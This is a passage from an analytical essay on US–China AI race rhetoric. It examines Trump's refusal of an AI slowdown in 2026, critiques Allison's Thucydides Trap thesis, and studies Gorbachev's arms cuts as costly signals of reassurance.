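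Trump answered the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, and claimed winning would help deal with the risks.

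Over the following days, Trump relied less on China as an argument. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he called the warnings "a hoax", said the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and clever president, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks did not mention China in the posts Garekar quotes. He accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told him to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down.

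Even so, on 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). External review sounds like Amodei's first step, though how closely it matches depends on who the reviewers are and what they may see. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected the third step at about the same time, despite progress at his summit with Xi.

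### Were they bound?

Race rhetoric did not stop American leaders from acting against it. After promising to win the race, Trump signed the June order, temporarily banned two leading models, let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China and agreed to official talks with Beijing.

One reason is that he had promised so little. A government that has said any European democracy may join its community has trouble justifying the exclusion of Poland, but a president who has promised to stay ahead of China can describe almost any policy as a way of doing so, as the White House did in June. This is consistent with Snyder and Borghard's argument that leaders like commitments that leave them room to move.

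Voters also probably would not have punished him for regulating AI. Fortune reported in May that much of Trump's base favoured it, and by September politicians in both parties were distancing themselves from data centres. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tried to measure how the public responds to race arguments, using a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. They told everyone that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead, others read one of two articles about the danger of war, and a control group read nothing more. Zhang and Dafoe asked all of them whether the country should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages.

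Readers of the call to stay ahead supported military investment and cooperation about equally, as did the control group. Only one of the articles about war, which quoted Elon Musk, led readers to prefer cooperation. This suggests that race arguments do not turn the public against restraint as easily as politicians may suppose. But even the control group had heard about an arms race, so the experiment could not show what people would think without hearing about one. The questions were also about China and the army rather than about testing AI models, and opinions may have changed in the eight years since.

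The people who could punish Trump were in the AI industry, which funds election campaigns. Transformer reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz had started a political fund with over $100 million to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". This pressure is ordinary lobbying, because a donor who dislikes a rule can threaten to withhold money whatever the president has said about China.

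The postponement in May looks more like lobbying or persuasion than entrapment. Rhetorical coercion works because politicians fear public embarrassment, but Sacks made his case in a private phone call. He may have chosen the race argument because he knew Trump believed it, which would make this a case of persuasion.

Trump did not give way when opponents publicly turned his race rhetoric against him. Phenomenal World reports that the return of Nvidia's H20 chip to the Chinese market angered security experts in Washington. The move clearly contradicted "Winning the Race", yet he went on to allow sales of the H200.

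Trump may also have used the race as cover. If the chief executives' absence was the real reason for cancelling the ceremony, competition with China was a more dignified excuse. In September he gave so many reasons for refusing a slowdown that it is hard to believe any one of them was decisive. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax doesn't need a race to justify ignoring it. His public remarks don't show whether he believed this. Krebs and Jackson advised against explanations that depend on politicians' private beliefs for this reason.

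Entrapment is more plausible for politicians who accept that the danger is real. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that it "doesn't run away", and immediately added that the United States must not lose its edge over China. A politician who wanted to act but feared being accused of helping Beijing might talk this way. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked him to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. But the president, who belonged to Johnson's party, opposed a slowdown, and an election was seven weeks away, so Johnson also had reasons to wait that were unrelated to what he had said about China.

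Officials inside the administration are harder to judge. In August some of them were circulating a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for the leading AI companies, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it stalled. If they dropped it because they expected someone to say it would help China, that would be a form of entrapment that leaves almost no evidence.

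Most of these tests were easy, however. A voluntary 30-day review takes an American company little time, and selling chips brings in money. Neither required Trump to admit that the United States would hold back. Amodei's proposal did require this, even though it promised to preserve the lead, and it is the one that Trump rejected in the language of the race. His rejection is consistent with entrapment, which should be strongest when a policy requires such an admission, but also with simple disagreement.

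Race rhetoric probably had more effect on what kind of oversight was acceptable. The June order provides for testing models' ability to hack, and the government justified its ban on Anthropic's models in the same terms. A politician can present such measures as part of beating China, since foreign hackers would exploit the same weaknesses, but a slowdown is much harder to present that way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and puts more weight on how companies build AI than on whether they should. Congress may find that emphasis easier to accept, but rules about how to build AI safely would not by themselves show Beijing that the United States was willing to slow down.

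## The Thucydides Trap as a frame for US–China technology rivalry

Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", but he didn't explain why coming second would be so bad. One explanation is the Thucydides Trap, a term that Harvard political scientist Graham Allison drew from ancient Greek history to describe the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Anyone who accepts the idea will see a Chinese lead in AI as more than a commercial setback, because it would suggest that China was taking America's place in the world. Eleven days later, Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House that the trap "can be overcome".

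### Sixteen cases

Thucydides was an Athenian general who wrote a history of the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. Athens had been growing stronger, and he wrote that it was "the fear that this instilled in Sparta that made war inevitable" (translation used in Allison 2020). Neither side has to want a war. Allison thinks that each side is then more likely to misjudge the other, and that both become vulnerable to accidents and other countries' quarrels, as when the assassination of an archduke set off the First World War.

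In a 2023 interview with the New Statesman, Graham Allison divided the ruling power's reaction into power, perception, psychology and politics. The ruling power can no longer get its way by making demands. It notices that a country it used to look down on now looks like an equal. Its people, who are used to being number one, feel that the newcomer threatens their identity, and its politicians then try not to let an opponent look tougher on national security.

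For his book *Destined for War* (2017), Allison and a team at Harvard looked for such contests over the past 500 years. They found 16, of which 12 ended in war.

| Period | Ruling power | Rising power | War? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 15th century | Portugal | Spain | No |
| Early 16th century | France | Habsburgs | Yes |
| 16th and 17th centuries | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | Yes |
| Early 17th century | Habsburgs | Sweden | Yes |
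| Mid to late 17th century | Dutch Republic | England | Yes |
| Late 17th to mid 18th century | France | Britain | Yes |
| Late 18th and early 19th centuries | Britain | France | Yes |
| Mid 19th century | France and Britain | Russia | Yes |
| Mid 19th century | France | Germany | Yes |
| Late 19th and early 20th centuries | China and Russia | Japan | Yes |
| Early 20th century | Britain | United States | No |
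| Early 20th century | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | Yes |
| Mid 20th century | Soviet Union, France and Britain | Germany | Yes |
| Mid 20th century | United States | Japan | Yes |
| 1940s to 1980s | United States | Soviet Union | No |
| 1990s onwards | Britain and France | Germany | No |

Twelve out of 16 is 75%, but 16 cases are too few to support a precise figure. Even if they were a random sample of all such contests, the underlying rate of war could plausibly be anything from 48% to 93%. To show that a rising challenger makes war more likely, Allison would also have to compare this rate with how often great powers fought when neither was rising, and his list does not include such pairs. The comparison matters because Europe's great powers were at war with somebody in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, whether or not one of them was overtaking another.

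Twelve of Allison's 14 cases that began before 1945 ended in war, but neither of the two since then has. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, and if that is right, the earlier wars are a poor guide to the United States and China. But two peaceful cases are too few to be very reassuring, and one of them is a questionable choice. Germany has been an ally of Britain and France since 1990, and few people expected it to fight them. Without that case, the overall rate of war rises from 75% to 80%, so correcting Allison's choices does not always weaken his thesis.

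Other entries in Allison's list depend on how one describes the conflict. In 1941 Japan's economy was a fraction of the size of America's, and its leaders attacked partly because an American embargo had cut off their oil. They hoped to dominate Asia but could not have displaced the United States as the leading power. In 1914 Germany was gaining on Britain, but its generals were more worried about the growth of Russia, which would make Germany the power that feared being overtaken. Allison counts the Cold War as peaceful even though Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea.

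In an appendix to his book, Allison replies that he included every case he could find rather than a sample, and that he never meant the list for statisticians. This fairly answers the charge that he picked cases to suit his thesis, but it does not supply the missing comparison. He also insists that war is not inevitable, citing the four peaceful cases, and he takes the nuclear objection seriously. In a January 2026 Caixin interview, *Graham Allison Sees 'Mutual Deterrence' Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*, he argued that the international security order was at greater risk of collapse, but the title indicates that he thought deterrence was steadying relations between the two countries.

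### Power shifts and war

Classicists have objected to the word "inevitable". Thucydides used a Greek verb meaning to force or compel, and people may feel compelled to fight a war they could have avoided. He also described an argument at Sparta in which Corinth, an ally that had its own quarrel with Athens, pressed for war, and King Archidamus advised delay. The assembly then voted for war. The historian Donald Kagan, in *The Outbreak of the Peloponnesian War* (1969), denied that Athenian power had been growing in the dozen years before the crisis. These objections weaken Allison's reading of Thucydides more than his thesis, since rising powers could still cause wars even if Athens did not.

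Many analysts share Allison's view. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have regarded uneven growth, and the resulting shifts in power, as a cause of war. But Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino, in *Lost in Transition* (2009), found that one great power has rarely overtaken another, that faster economic growth was seldom the reason, and that most of these transitions were peaceful. Their conclusions differ from Allison's partly because they looked for cases in which one country actually overtook another, whereas he includes those in which it only threatened to.

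China may no longer be rising relative to the United States, at least on one common measure. Allison (2023), in *Averting the Grandest Collision of all time*, wrote that China's economy had grown from half the size of America's to three quarters during Xi's first decade in power, measured at market exchange rates. But that ratio peaked in 2021 and was below two thirds by 2024, partly because the yuan weakened and American prices rose faster than Chinese ones.

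The New Statesman asked him about China's slowdown the same month he published those figures. He replied that China's economy was already larger than America's in purchasing power, which adjusts for lower prices in China. Both statistics are legitimate, but he used one to show that China was rising and then switched to the other when the first became less favourable. He made a stronger point when he cited China's position as the main supplier of critical materials, which Beijing demonstrated with its controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths.

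Slower growth in China would not necessarily reduce the risk of war. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued in *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem* (2021) that the most dangerous country is one whose rise is ending, because its leaders may decide to act before their chances get worse. If so, Allison has misidentified the danger, but he is right that leaders' expectations about future power can lead to war.

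### How a technical lead becomes a world rank

Around the end of 2019, Allison applied the trap to AI in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest, and thanked an anonymous technology leader for collaborating. Harvard's listing, Allison and Schmidt, *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, identifies the collaborator as Eric Schmidt, who then chaired the national commission on AI. They described a "Thucydidean rivalry" in which AI was a race that the United States "can and must win". They predicted that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years before China caught up and quickly passed it.

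Their evidence was a series of rankings. One mobile payment service had 900 million users in China, while Apple's had 22 million in the United States. Chinese companies led in speech recognition and commercial drones, and China filed more AI patents. In facial recognition, they wrote, the United States had "essentially conceded the race" over privacy concerns. In a contest over rank, deciding not to build something counts as a defeat, even though Americans who opposed cameras that could identify everyone on the street probably did not think they were giving up a place in the world order.

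In *The Great Tech Rivalry*, Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) extended this method to six technologies, including AI, computer chips and green energy. They wrote that China was already "No. 1" in some races and on course to overtake the United States within a decade in others. Their chapter on AI begins with Schmidt's judgement that China was a "full-spectrum peer competitor". This was not an independent assessment, because he and Allison had used the same phrase in their essay.

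Such rankings depend heavily on what they measure. Allison and Schmidt thought that brainpower mattered more than computing power in AI, and that China's vast supply of data would give it an overwhelming advantage if progress came mainly from applying existing methods. By 2026, a shortage of advanced chips was the main constraint on Chinese developers. The essay correctly predicted that the United States would keep its lead in chips, and said that research breakthroughs would favour it, but neither point counted for much in the overall verdict, so the ranking would have misdirected a government that planned around it.

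Allison seems unsure what being first would involve. In *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024), written after a meeting of American security experts, he reported that they were almost unanimous that the United States must remain the leader in AI. Since Xi had a similar ambition, Allison concluded that AI was "at the forefront of the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". He then wrote that the two countries were competing for supremacy in AI, "whatever that means". According to the subtitle of a Foreign Affairs essay against the idea of an AI race, neither country can achieve true dominance in technology, in which case there may be no first place to win.

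Thinking in terms of rank also makes one country's gain the other's loss. If Chinese researchers build a better model for detecting cancer, American patients lose nothing and may benefit, but the United States drops a place. In the opening section's assurance game, joint restraint leaves both sides better off than a race. If they care only about rank, joint restraint can't benefit both. An agreement to slow down then merely preserves the leader's position, an objection the Chinese scholar Xin Qiang made to Amodei's proposal in 2026.

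Allison has consistently argued for cooperation as well as competition, and he does not think the two countries care only about rank. In their essay, he and Schmidt recommended that Americans and Chinese explore limits on an AI race together. In 2024 he pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union would each have liked to be the only nuclear power, but each one's second choice was that no other country join them, so they worked together to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Each also wanted the other to have electronic locks to prevent unauthorised launches. Allison warned that AI would be harder to manage because private companies own it, but he thought the precedent was good enough to justify talks.

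### The last good time to act

Joseph Nye, a colleague of Allison's at Harvard, warned in his textbook *Understanding International Conflicts* that believing war is inevitable can help cause it. The Thucydides Trap could become such a self-fulfilling prophecy.

First, leaders come to expect a conflict. In early 2023 an American general, Mike Minihan, wrote in a leaked memo, "My gut tells me we will fight in 2025." He thought the Taiwanese and American elections due in 2024 might give Xi an opportunity, and there is no sign that he got the idea from Allison. No war came in 2025, but an officer who believes such a forecast will prepare for war, and China's officers can see the preparations.

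Second, leaders who expect a conflict start to read ambiguous acts as bids for supremacy. In their essay, Allison and Schmidt drew on a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and wrote that the targets in China's 2017 plan put the country "on a path to dominance". The plan's wording allowed a milder interpretation, but someone who expected a rising power to mount a challenge would have little reason to prefer it.

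The third and most dangerous step is to conclude that, if the rival is growing stronger and a conflict is coming, the best time to have it is now. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of Germany's general staff, told the Kaiser in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that it had better come soon. Russia was modernising its army, and German planners expected it to be much stronger by 1917.

Expecting a conflict can give a leader reason to start it. Suppose a leader values winning at 100, continued peace at 50 and losing at 0, and that fighting subtracts 30 whoever wins. The leader thinks the country has a 60% chance of winning today but will have only a 40% chance in ten years. Fighting is therefore worth 60 − 30 = 30 now and 40 − 30 = 10 later. If *q* is the probability that the conflict will come anyway, waiting is worth 10*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 40*q*, which is less than 30 whenever *q* is above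 50%. A leader who puts the risk of conflict at 30% values waiting at 38 and will wait, while one who takes Allison's 75% as a forecast values it at only 20 and will attack.

The leader must also believe that the balance is shifting. If the chance of winning stayed at 60%, waiting would never be worse than attacking, however likely the conflict was. The Thucydides Trap is unusual in encouraging both the belief that conflict is likely and the belief that the balance is shifting.

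Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China far more destructive than this. If the loss from fighting were set at 100, a leader would have to be about 82% sure that war was coming before attacking. But a government that wants to stop a rival from overtaking it in AI has less destructive options, such as sabotaging a data centre or tightening export controls, and the argument for acting early applies to those too. AI may also make the fear of being overtaken worse. Rendall and colleagues expect it to create widespread uncertainty about the balance of power, so each government could believe it was becoming weaker relative to the other.

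### Looking for a decision it changed

Allison has had the chance to influence governments. According to Harvard Kennedy School, where he teaches, he visits China every quarter and has discussed ways of escaping the trap with Xi and senior aides. Politico's *Why Everyone in the White House Is Reading Greek History* (2017) reported that he had briefed the staff of Trump's National Security Council. After the 2020 election, he and his colleagues wrote transition memos about the rivalry, and the one on technology became *The Great Tech Rivalry*. These contacts would meet Biggs's test, though, only if someone in power acted differently as a result.

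The 2022 chip controls, meant to keep "as large of a lead as possible," are what one might expect from officials who feared losing first place, and some of them had probably read Allison. But these officials may have influenced Allison as much as he influenced them. Allison and colleagues list Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls, as a main source for their chapter on AI, and quote his White House colleague Tarun Chhabra in their summary. The Commerce Department's stated reasons for the controls were weapons and human rights, which would have been reasons for controls even if China had been in decline.

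It is just as hard to show that the essay influenced Schmidt's commission. Schmidt and Allison wrote that they hoped to help the commission find a winning strategy, and its final report described China as determined to win. But the essay quotes a speech from the commission's November 2019 conference, and by then the commission's interim report already referred to China many times. Schmidt, Matheny and Allison belonged to the same circle and had come to similar conclusions, so a resemblance between their documents does not show who persuaded whom.

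Trump seems to have been largely unaffected by the idea of the Thucydides Trap. Robert Daly, a China specialist, wrote in ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop ‘Constructive Strategic Stability’)* (2026) that the president's team had gone to Beijing that May to sell things, and had treated relations as "a bean-counting exercise rather than as a great historic question". Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip is also hard to reconcile with a fear of being overtaken. He constantly talked about the race, but apparently without believing the theory of history that would have made it frightening.

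The ways the idea of the Thucydides Trap could have reached policymakers are therefore well documented, but they don't establish that it changed a policy. Minutes of a meeting where an official argued for acting before China pulled ahead, and persuaded colleagues who had opposed it, would be much better evidence. Governments rarely release such records within ten years.

### What Xi means by it

Xi has used the phrase for more than a decade, and his wording has changed.

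| Date | Audience | What Xi said |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Business leaders and officials in Seattle | There is no such trap, but major countries might create one by repeated strategic miscalculation |
| October 2023 | Senator Chuck Schumer, in Beijing | The trap is "not inevitable" |
| November 2024 | President Biden, in Lima | It is not a historical inevitability |
| May 2026 | President Trump, in Beijing | Can the two countries "overcome" it? |
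| September 2026 | President Trump, in Washington | It "can be overcome" |

In 2015 Xi Jinping came close to describing a self-fulfilling prophecy, since he thought that countries could make the Thucydides Trap real by misjudging each other. By 2026 he was asking how to get past it, which implies that it exists. He evidently chose his words with care, because the interpreter's version of the question in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026) matches the official text in Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026) almost word for word. He then asked whether the two countries could create "a new paradigm" for relations between major powers.

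Some commentators took this as an offer of restraint. Barragán (2026), in *Xi recupera la 'trampa de Tucídides' ante Trump*, a column in the Spanish newspaper Público, read Xi as rejecting the idea that China's rise must lead to confrontation. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, read it as inviting each country to stop treating the other's successes as threats. Wang quoted Xi's remark in Washington that China's rejuvenation and making America great again could "go hand in hand", but also wrote that China did not intend to give up its pursuit of technological strength.

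Others took Xi's words as an insult. Hilden's *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face* collects posts by Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies, and Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia. Both took Xi to mean that America was declining and China was replacing it, and McFaul found it odd that a president would let this pass in the White House. Their suspicion has some support in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, where Danny Haiphong wrote that the summit had revealed "a fundamental shift in the global balance of power" (*Lessons from the U.S.-China summit*, 2026). But Haiphong didn't mention the trap, and he is a columnist whose views are not necessarily Xi's.

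The two readings are compatible, since Xi could sincerely want to avoid a war and also believe that time is on China's side. Allison's theory requires a rising power and a ruling one, so anyone who applies it to these two countries, as many American officials have, implies that China is gaining on the United States. A ruling power can lose its lead without declining in absolute terms, and the American economy has continued to grow.

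The phrase is weak evidence of China's intentions, because both a security-seeking China and an expansionist one would want Americans to stop fearing its rise. The expansionist would want this because a less fearful United States would put up less resistance. The sentence about overcoming the trap commits China to nothing. It also doesn't specify who should overcome the trap, and an American who already believes in it may suspect that Xi wants the United States to move aside.

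### A warning or a forecast

At the Davos summit in January 2023, a Chinese delegate asked Allison whether he might be responsible for a self-fulfilling prophecy. He answered, "No, blame Thucydides." His more serious defence is that leaders are more likely to avoid a danger that somebody has described to them. He told the New Statesman that structural forces determine about 80% of events, and that becoming fatalistic about them would be as much of a mistake as ignoring them.

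Allison has also proposed ways to avoid the trap. In 2019 he recommended President Kennedy's idea of a world "safe for diversity", in which countries with different political systems compete peacefully (ChinaFile, *Graham Allison on Avoiding the Thucydides Trap*, 2019). Later he pointed to the treaty that the Song dynasty signed in 1005 with the neighbouring Liao kingdom, which it could not defeat. Under the treaty the two remained rivals in some matters and partners in others, and Allison credits it with about 120 years of peace. The Song had to make annual payments to the Liao, an arrangement that would be politically difficult to propose in the United States.

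Kennedy's example is the best support for Allison's defence. Before the Cuban missile crisis he had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's account of how Europe's governments blundered into war in 1914. According to his brother Robert, he was determined that nobody would be able to write a similar book about October 1962. The historical frame made him more careful during the crisis. Merton would have called the prediction of another 1914 a suicidal prophecy.

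In the race narrative, the rival is usually to blame, whereas Allison holds that two governments can stumble into a war that neither wants. An American official who believed this might see China's mineral controls as a sign of fear and try to reassure it, which is the right response under the spiral model. After the May 2026 summit, Allison told the Chinese broadcaster CGTN that Trump and Xi both recognised the danger and were looking for a new way to manage relations. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but two meetings in five months are at least consistent with his claim.

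Kennedy learned from Tuchman that leaders in 1914 had miscalculated, which a president can try to avoid. Allison adds that the underlying cause is a shift in power, which no president can do much about except by slowing the rival down. On AI, he has argued firmly for competing, writing that the United States must win and that Americans needed to recognise a serious competitor to get their "competitive juices flowing". In Xi's 2015 version, miscalculation creates the trap, so leaders can do more to avoid it and have less reason to hurry.

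## Gorbachev's arms cuts and how reassurance works

The Cold War is one of the four peaceful cases on Graham Allison's list, and few people expected it to end as it did. Between 1985 and 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing nuclear weapons, agreed to give up about twice as many missiles as the United States did, and announced he would cut his armed forces by half a million troops whether or not other countries did the same. He was trying to persuade American leaders that the Soviet Union no longer threatened their country. It took him more than four years, and they ignored or discounted much of what he did.

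### An arms race in reverse

In a talk at Harvard in 1961, Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, argued that the superpowers might answer each other's conciliatory moves because they were already used to answering military ones, according to the student newspaper's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He thought the habits behind an arms race could also be used to end it, a method his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) named Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

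A government using GRIT announces a small concession in advance, carries it out without waiting for an agreement, and invites the rival to respond in kind. If the rival does, the next concession can carry more risk. The concessions should also differ in kind, so that they do not all weaken the same part of the country's defences. The Belfer Center explains that Osgood wanted each one to be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), adds that governments can take unilateral steps faster than they can negotiate treaties, but that rivals are often sceptical of such steps and usually have no agreed way to check them.

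President Kennedy knew Osgood's book. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, and less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, and they had been discussing a test ban for years, so it is hard to say how much his announcement contributed to the treaty.

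### When a gesture is evidence

A small, reversible concession is unconvincing because an expansionist state can make it too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Gestures that carry such risks are then costly signals. He developed the theory in a 2005 book and applied it to Gorbachev.

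In the opening section's example, a rival's bid for dominance lowered a state's confidence that the rival was security-seeking to 64%, just below the two-thirds the state needed to hold back. Suppose the rival now makes a concession that a security-seeking state would have a 70% chance of making, and an expansionist state a 20% chance. Of every 100 possible rivals, 64 are security-seeking and 36 are expansionist. About 45 of the security-seekers and 7 of the expansionists would make the concession. Security-seekers therefore make up about 45 of the 52 who concede, so the state's confidence rises to 86%.

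Even a sincere-sounding promise leaves confidence that the rival is a security-seeker at 64% if expansionists would make it just as often. If the rival had a chance to make the concession and declined, confidence would fall to 40%, because most expansionists would decline and most security-seekers would not.

Several small steps of the kind Osgood proposed can add up to a strong signal, even though Kydd's theory seems to count against them. Suppose a security-seeking state would take a small step with probability 0.7 and an expansionist with probability 0.5. One step raises confidence that the state is security-seeking from 64% to only 71%, but four raise it to 87%, slightly more than the single large concession did. This assumes that each step provides new evidence. An expansionist that had decided to pose as peaceful would probably take all four, so the last three would reveal very little.

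### The test moratorium of 1985

Gorbachev's first large gesture closely followed Osgood's method. In July 1985, four months after taking office, he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons for five months from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join, but Reagan refused. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reports that he said the United States was behind in perfecting advanced weapons and would stop testing only once it had caught up. Reagan instead invited Soviet observers to watch an American test in Nevada.

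The Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium as a "propaganda ploy", according to Time, which itself called the moratorium rather self-serving. In Kydd's terms, the administration had a point. If the Soviet Union was ahead, as Reagan believed, even an expansionist Soviet leader could have accepted a five-month pause, especially one that embarrassed Washington and could end at any moment.

In December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that, if the United States joined the halt in nuclear testing, American inspectors could enter the Soviet Union to settle suspicions of cheating. Soviet governments had refused such visits for 25 years, and Time reports that the Reagan administration suddenly began to listen. The offer was vague, but a state that planned to cheat would have been much more reluctant to offer inspections than to stop testing for a few months.

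Gorbachev sacrificed more as he kept extending the moratorium while American tests continued. In August 1986 he prolonged it to the end of the year. FBIS (1986), the American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that he was mainly appealing to Reagan's critics in the West. But it also noted his unusual efforts to justify the extension to Soviet viewers, and inferred that the policy puzzled people at home and that he might face pressure to resume testing. American analysts therefore had some evidence that the moratorium carried political risk for him.

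Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing did not change American policy. A State Department spokesman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, said that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies. The administration wanted to test its own new weapons, and would have wanted to even if it had been certain of Gorbachev's good intentions. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

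Gorbachev was frustrated that Washington would not put his proposals to the test. In January 1986 he had also proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. That April he asked visiting members of the US Congress "why not catch Gorbachev at his word" if this was propaganda. Reagan had welcomed the plan in his diary and ordered officials to study it, but the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, notes that Gorbachev always believed the West had ignored it. He could not see that his gesture had made an impression, so it did nothing to reassure him about the Americans.

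### The missile treaty of 1987

The abolition plan did lead to one agreement, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes it as all that Soviet leaders could salvage from the plan. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It abolished all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016) calls it the Cold War's most dramatic nuclear arms reduction treaty.

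The Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States, 1,752 to 859 according to the campaign group NuclearBan.US. The Soviet total included SS-20 missiles in the Far East, which Moscow had always insisted were irrelevant to the talks about Europe.

But Gorbachev gave up less than the number of missiles suggests. The American missiles in Europe could hit targets deep inside the Soviet Union within minutes, whereas the SS-20s could not reach most of the United States, so the treaty removed a serious threat to his country. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that an agreement need not be symmetrical as long as each side thinks it has gained security. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that both sides were deterred from war before these missiles arrived and while the missiles were being destroyed. The Soviet Union therefore gave up little security, and an expansionist government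 might have accepted the same cuts.

Accepting inspection was better evidence of Soviet intentions, because a government that meant to hide missiles would have had far more to fear from it than one that did not. The treaty allowed each country's inspectors to visit the other's missile bases and to keep watch outside a missile factory. Soviet officials had long treated such visits as spying. Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification* that accepting intrusive inspection makes leaders vulnerable and is therefore a way to show trust, although people usually think of inspection as a substitute for trust. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust, according to the History News Network.

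Refusing inspection is much weaker evidence of bad intentions than accepting it is of good ones. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) notes that when the talks moved on to longer-range weapons, the US Navy opposed inspections of its cruise missiles at sea. Armed forces have secrets to protect whether or not their governments plan to attack anyone.

The treaty and a series of summits changed Reagan's mind about Gorbachev. In Moscow in May 1988 he took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire". His officials were more cautious. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), a study of how American leaders interpreted nine Soviet gestures, quotes an intelligence estimate from December 1988 that Gorbachev had not yet changed the "basic elements of Soviet defense policy". Critics of the treaty complained that it removed missiles that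 had helped protect western Europe but left the larger Soviet army in place.

### Half a million troops

Gorbachev next addressed that complaint at the Moscow summit, where he proposed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, each withdraw 500,000 troops from their forces in Europe. American officials replied that they had seen most of his programme before and had largely rejected it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*. That autumn he decided to make a cut of the same size on his own.

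In a speech at the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev promised to reduce the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people within two years "on a unilateral basis" (Gorbachev 1988, reprinted in *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*). He would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991. About 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave those three countries, along with units for assault landings and river crossings.

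The choice of units revealed more about Gorbachev's intentions than the number of soldiers did. An army defending East Germany may need tanks to counter-attack, but it has little use for equipment to carry an assault across West German rivers. An expansionist leader who had to save money would have disbanded the units with that equipment last.

Nikita Khrushchev, an earlier Soviet leader, had announced a much larger cut, of 1.2 million troops, in January 1960. Bowen found that American officials believed his figures but did not revise their view of Soviet intentions. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, thought the cut made sense for a leader who was relying more on nuclear missiles and needed workers for the civilian economy. An expansionist Soviet Union would have had the same reasons to make the cut, so it revealed little about Soviet aims. Khrushchev suspended the cut the following year,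 during a crisis over Berlin.

Gorbachev's cut surprised the American intelligence agencies. In November 1988 they had judged that the Soviet Union would rather negotiate mutual reductions than cut unilaterally, and that it might pass off a reorganisation of its army as a cut. Douglas MacEachin, head of the CIA's office of Soviet analysis, was testifying to a Senate committee as Gorbachev spoke, and had just dismissed rumours of very large cuts as "totally unfounded". When the news arrived, he admitted that if his office had predicted a cut of 500,000 troops a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". His colleagues had struggled to get a hearing for the idea of a cut of even 50,000.

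A gesture that surprises experts should change their minds more than one they expected. But George H. W. Bush, who had just been elected president, told Gorbachev that afternoon that he needed "a little time to review the issues". His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought Gorbachev was trying to lull the West into lowering its guard. Some allies also worried about the effect on their voters. Italian officials complained to an American envoy that the public would be less willing to pay for defence if it felt safer, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

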